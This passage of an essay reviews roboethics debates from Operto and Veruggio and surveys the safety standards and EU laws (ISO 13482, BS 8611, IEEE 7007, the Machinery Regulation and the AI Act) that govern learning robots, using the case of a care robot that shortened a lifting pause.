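Researchers had already begun to build examples. One group wrote Jeremy, a program that gave advice based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Another of its programs, W.D., used W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties, any of which a stronger one can override. A third, MedEthEx, used machine learning to find a principle for one type of dilemma in medical ethics. Powers's proposal to add constraints in stages and the work of the roboticist Ron Arkin belong to the same movement. Arkin argues that armed robots, though imperfect, could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers.

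The problem of culture is sharper for machines with a programmed moral code, because programmers have to choose particular values. Capurro quotes Michael Nagenborg, who asks whether such machines will follow "universal values" or specific Western or African concepts. Capurro thinks that a moral code in a microprocessor has nothing in common with human moral reflection, and that the machine's decisions ultimately depend on the programmer.

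Operto replies that the discussion has absorbed too much myth. She calls this myth the "robotics ideology", a mixture of old legends such as the Golem and Frankenstein with the modern image of the robot as a nearly perfect rational being. She thinks roboticists need to separate their science from this myth, much as chemists once had to separate theirs from alchemy. She says that even experts borrow from literature when they explain robots to the public. Many people have therefore taken roboethics to mean that learning robots will "decide" which action is most ethical, perhaps better than humans because they have no passions. She observes that in everyday life, digital machines have bugs, behave incomprehensibly and break down when people need them most.

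Her example is the trolley problem. In her version, a tram can't brake, and the driver must steer it towards either one elderly person or two children. Applied to self-driving cars, the puzzle makes the car choose whom to hit. Operto thinks this confuses people about the decisions that matter, which manufacturers and regulators make long before any crash:

- how much safer than a human driver a car must be before it goes on sale
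- whether the car or the person has the final say in a difficult situation
- who may use or sell the data that the car collects about its passengers
- whether advertisements promise more autonomy than the car has

She is right that these questions deserve more attention. Abbo and colleagues likewise left trolley-type moral dilemmas outside the scope of their review, and only three of the 43 papers they reviewed raised any. But Operto goes too far in treating the trolley problem as a distraction. She asks who decided that speed was worth so many lives on the road, which is also a question about trading some people's safety for others' benefit. It is fair to put the trolley problem to people who design cars, even though it poorly describes what happens inside one.

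### Does the reply still hold?

Some of Operto's claims about the technology are out of date. In 2018 she said that robots excelled at routine tasks, that humans were still more reliable in unexpected situations, and that cars were far from the higher levels of autonomy. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Many newer robots run on large neural networks trained on text, images and recorded movements, and can follow instructions that nobody programmed them to follow, which is hard to describe without a verb like "choose" or "decide".

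Saying that a robot "decides" need not revive the myth of the Golem. In the interview with Operto, Veruggio proposed marking the properties of machines with a star, so that humans have intelligence and robots have "intelligence*". On the same principle, we can say that a robot "decides*" to stop a lift without implying that it has a conscience or deserves blame.

Operto's insistence on human responsibility has held up better. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, from the Spanish artificial intelligence institute IIIA-CSIC, summarises work that began at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in September 2023. Specialists in robotics, computer science, philosophy and the social sciences concluded there that responsible robotics is about the responsibility of humans, not machines. Their core values include dignity and autonomy. They want robots to respect every person's worth and support people's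 ability to act in their own interests.

Machine ethics is still necessary. The guest editors of the 2011 issue, Veruggio and colleagues, had already included it alongside roboethics, and robots that learn make it harder to avoid. If designers can't write each response in advance, they have to train the robot to behave acceptably towards people they will never meet. A robot trained mostly on material from rich countries may follow those countries' manners in every home, and may also repeat the stereotypes that Operto warned about in 2010. The manufacturer would have to test for this separately in each country where it sells the robot, with the people who will live with it.

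## What guidelines and safety standards did roboethics call for, and what exists now?

A manufacturer is more likely to run such tests if somebody requires them, and by 2011 the founders of roboethics wanted rules as well as debate. Veruggio and colleagues mention Operto's hope for "regulatory guidelines" but don't name any particular rule. Veruggio had been more concrete in 2010, in Veruggio and Operto's joint interview, where he made these requests:

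- International standards committees should make a "huge effort" to write safety standards for robots, as they do for other machines and appliances.
- Legislators should write new laws on how robots move around workplaces and public spaces, with clear rules about who is liable for what they do.
- Humankind should decide, after a thorough international debate, whether to give any robot a "license to kill".

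Veruggio wanted robots to be identifiable and their decisions traceable, and he thought engineers might have to limit the autonomy of robots that could hurt people. He hoped that most nations would eventually adopt laws based on a shared ethics of robotics, but they haven't. ISO and IEEE publish international standards, which are voluntary. The European Union has binding laws, but they cover only products that companies sell or put into use in Europe.

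### How a standard, a guideline and a law differ

A safety standard is a technical document that a committee of experts agrees on and a standards body publishes. It lists hazards, such as crushing someone or tipping over, and sets requirements for controlling them, preferably ones an engineer can test. For the lifting robot, it might limit how hard the arms can press on a resident's ribs. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

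Ethics guidelines cover harms that are harder to measure, such as humiliation. They mostly list issues for designers to consider, and ignoring them carries no penalty in itself.

EU product law is binding, and authorities can take a product off the market if it breaks the rules. The law deliberately sets only general "essential requirements" for health and safety and leaves most of the technical detail to voluntary standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has officially listed for the purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that it meets those requirements, so following the standard can become the usual way to comply.

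These are the main documents that bear on Veruggio's requests:

| Document | What it is | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | International safety standard for service robots | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026 |
| BS 8611 | British guide to ethical hazards | Published in 2016, revised in 2023 |
| IEEE 7007 | International standard for ethical terms in robotics | Published in 2021 |
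| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law on the safety of machines | Adopted in 2023; applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law on AI systems | Applies in part; takes full effect in 2028 |

### Safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) partly met Veruggio's first request within four years with the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers "personal care robots". *Robotics*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that the revision broadens the subject to "service robots". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the new edition as covering personal and commercial robots and the conditions under which a robot may touch a person.

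Manufacturers need guidelines and safety standards. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before. Sales of consumer service robots rose by 37 per cent.

The new edition of ISO 13482 excludes industrial and medical uses. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, excludes robots that lift people and robots in places open to the public. Operto's "robot segregation era" has ended in the care home, but ISO still has separate standards for industrial robots and the robots covered by ISO 13482.

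This makes the lifting robot hard to classify, though the resident's risk of fainting is the same under any classification. It isn't an industrial robot, and in Europe a hoist for people with disabilities is usually a medical device. If the company sells its robot as a medical device, it should consult a separate 2019 standard for medical robots that help people with an impairment.

Humanoid robots raise a newer problem, because cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, may cause a robot balancing on two legs to fall on someone. ISO has begun work on a separate standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. The federation counts about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 and lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

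### Ethics guidelines

BS 8611, from the British Standards Institution (BSI), comes closest to the guidelines that roboethics called for. As in a safety assessment, designers look for "ethical hazards", such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot, then estimate the risk and try to reduce it. Ethical harm includes damage to psychological wellbeing, society and the environment. The robot that handles residents like parcels would therefore be a problem under BS 8611 even if it caused no physical injury.

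The method suits engineers, who already know how to keep a list of hazards, but it is weakened by the lack of a common unit for ethical risks. A designer can measure how hard a robot grips, but how degrading the grip feels is a matter of judgment, and the person being lifted usually isn't the one who makes it. BS 8611 is also guidance, so a manufacturer can't use it to certify that a robot is ethical.

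IEEE 7007 is more limited. It is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "norm" and "ethical violation" and the logical relations between them. Engineers from different companies can use the terms in the same way, and software can reason with the definitions. Agreed definitions also help people uncover the assumptions beneath their debate, as Operto wanted. But a company could use every term correctly and still build an unsafe robot, such as one that lifts people to their feet too fast.

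### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), meets more of Veruggio's legal requests than any earlier EU machinery law. It replaces a 2006 directive that had gaps on AI and robotics, according to a February 2020 Commission report. The new regulation's preamble refers to machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to change after the sale. A learning machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, which is the sort of limit on autonomy that Veruggio had in mind. Manufacturers must also protect safety functions against malicious outsiders, another of his worries in 2010. They must consider the psychological stress of working with a machine and how little an ordinary consumer may know about it.

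This would have been useful to the company that made the lifting robot before the accident. The company intended the robot to adapt to residents, so it should have assessed what could happen if the robot changed the pause. If the care home had installed its own software to remove the pause, and this had created a danger that required significant new protective measures, the care home itself would have had to assess the altered robot.

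A summary by the European Parliament also lists six categories of machinery that must have third-party assessment, including safety components that keep evolving through machine learning. Whether the lifting robot qualifies could depend on how the company describes the pause. A robot that learns to change the pause seems to need outside assessment if the pause is a safety function, but the company may call it a comfort setting and try to do the assessment itself. That would be a bad reading of the rules, since the pause is there to stop people fainting, but an authority would have to notice and object.

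The Regulation leaves out many household appliances, which come under other EU safety laws. It also does little to meet Veruggio's request for rules on robots in public spaces. Where it covers road vehicles, it excludes the risks of driving on public roads. A company running a robot like DustCart, the rubbish collector in the 2011 special issue, would still need to check national and local traffic rules.

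### Which AI Act date applies to a robot?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in certain products that need third-party safety assessment, and AI for listed sensitive purposes such as recognising emotions. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. It delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for the products, partly because the necessary standards weren't ready.

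Neither date applies directly to most robots. A robot is usually a machine, and the same amendment removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

There are two exceptions. If the lifting robot is a medical device and its AI counts as high-risk under the product rules, the AI Act's own duties apply from 2 August 2028. If the robot also has software to read residents' emotions, the duties for that software apply from 2 December 2027.

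For robots that stay under the Act, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Even then, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Trade unionists dislike the special treatment of machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that it leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until the Commission acts. They point out that although manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, is calmer in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It says the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish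 them, though their real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The complaint about the next two years is somewhat overstated, because under the new timetable the product duties would not have started before August 2028 anyway, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027. The greater danger comes afterwards, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not automatically return if the Commission is late or if Parliament or the Council blocks its text.

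The duties that the Commission must carry over also fall mainly on manufacturers. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists among them risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They don't include the duties in the AI Act's separate article on organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee those systems. For an ordinary care robot, the care home's duties would come mostly from workplace safety law and national rules on care.

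### Tracing one shortened pause

Traceability is a good test of these documents, because an investigator would need it to find out why the robot shortened the pause.

A safety standard such as ISO 13482 helps by having the company document the hazards it identified and the protective measures it chose, and give users the information they need. These documents could show whether anyone had thought about fainting, but not what the robot did on the day of the accident.

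BS 8611 includes the principle that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot and its behaviour. This is close to Veruggio's request for identifiable robots, but it doesn't specify which data a company should store. IEEE 7007 provides terms for describing transparency and accountability, but doesn't require robots to have a recorder.

The Machinery Regulation is stricter. When a learning system performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for those records to be kept for a year. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must be kept for five years. Both sets of records are solely for showing a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for requesting them. The Regulation gives the injured woman no right to see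 them, so she would still need a court to order disclosure.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Commission must reflect this requirement when it adds to the Machinery Regulation.

Ståhl and Romani give an invented example of what can happen without such records. An AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver is easy to blame.

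Even a perfect log might show only that the pause had fallen to two seconds by Tuesday, and not the decision that mattered, which was the designer's choice to reward the robot for speed. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the published result of the Dagstuhl seminar, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) therefore define accountability more broadly, as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes to specific actors. They follow the robot from design through updates to maintenance, and ask at each stage who may change it. They also recommend that an independent organisation check the prototype before deployment, including its software, its risk assessment and its behaviour under abnormal conditions.

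Their proposal is the closest to what Veruggio wanted in 2010, but it has no legal force. It would also be expensive for small manufacturers, and about 98 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble. It would make sense to start with robots that lift, carry or restrain people.

### Lethal robots

Veruggio requested an international debate on a robot's "license to kill", which he considered too grave for any one nation to decide on. States have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a binding treaty, and in practice each state still largely decides for itself. The EU's product laws don't regulate these weapons fully either, because the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons that fall under the EU's firearms directive and the AI Act exempts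 systems used solely for military purposes.

### The magazine returns to the subject

In December 2025 *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* published another special issue on the subject. Its guest editors, Torresen, Laschi and colleagues (2025), introduced it in *Robot Ethics*. The 2011 editors had favoured broad articles for newcomers, but in its call for papers for the new issue, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society asked for concrete examples from research projects, case studies on legal questions and work on relevant standards. The call focused on robot assistants in personal and public settings, where they now meet a wider range of people.

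The call also sought contributors from the global north and south, which was overdue. Araiza-Illan and colleagues, whose article the magazine accepted in 2025, acknowledge that they mostly represent the global north and that their roadmap doesn't cover legal aspects.

The field's name has changed too. In 2011 the guest editors used "robot ethics" to mean the code of conduct inside a machine, but in the 2025 issue it means the whole subject, including what Veruggio and Operto call roboethics. The society's technical committee now also uses the name Robot Ethics. It remains a forum where roboticists can raise ethical questions with one another and with specialists from other fields, and it cannot make binding rules. Standards work continues alongside it. Edson Prestes, a guest editor of the 2025 issue, led the group that wrote IEEE 7007.

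There is little evidence that Operto's 2011 article influenced any of these documents. She cites it in her 2018 chapter, which shows continuity in her own thinking but not influence on others. The Roboethics Roadmap does appear in later work, since Araiza-Illan and colleagues, who date it to 2007, include it in their short history of the field along with BS 8611 and IEEE's guidance on ethical design. Two contributors to the 2011 special issue, Thomas Powers and Pericle Salvini, also contributed to the 2025 roadmap. But neither fact shows that anyone drafted a rule because of Operto's article. The Machinery Regulation's preamble relies on the Commission's 2020 report to explain why the law should cover the risks of new digital technologies.
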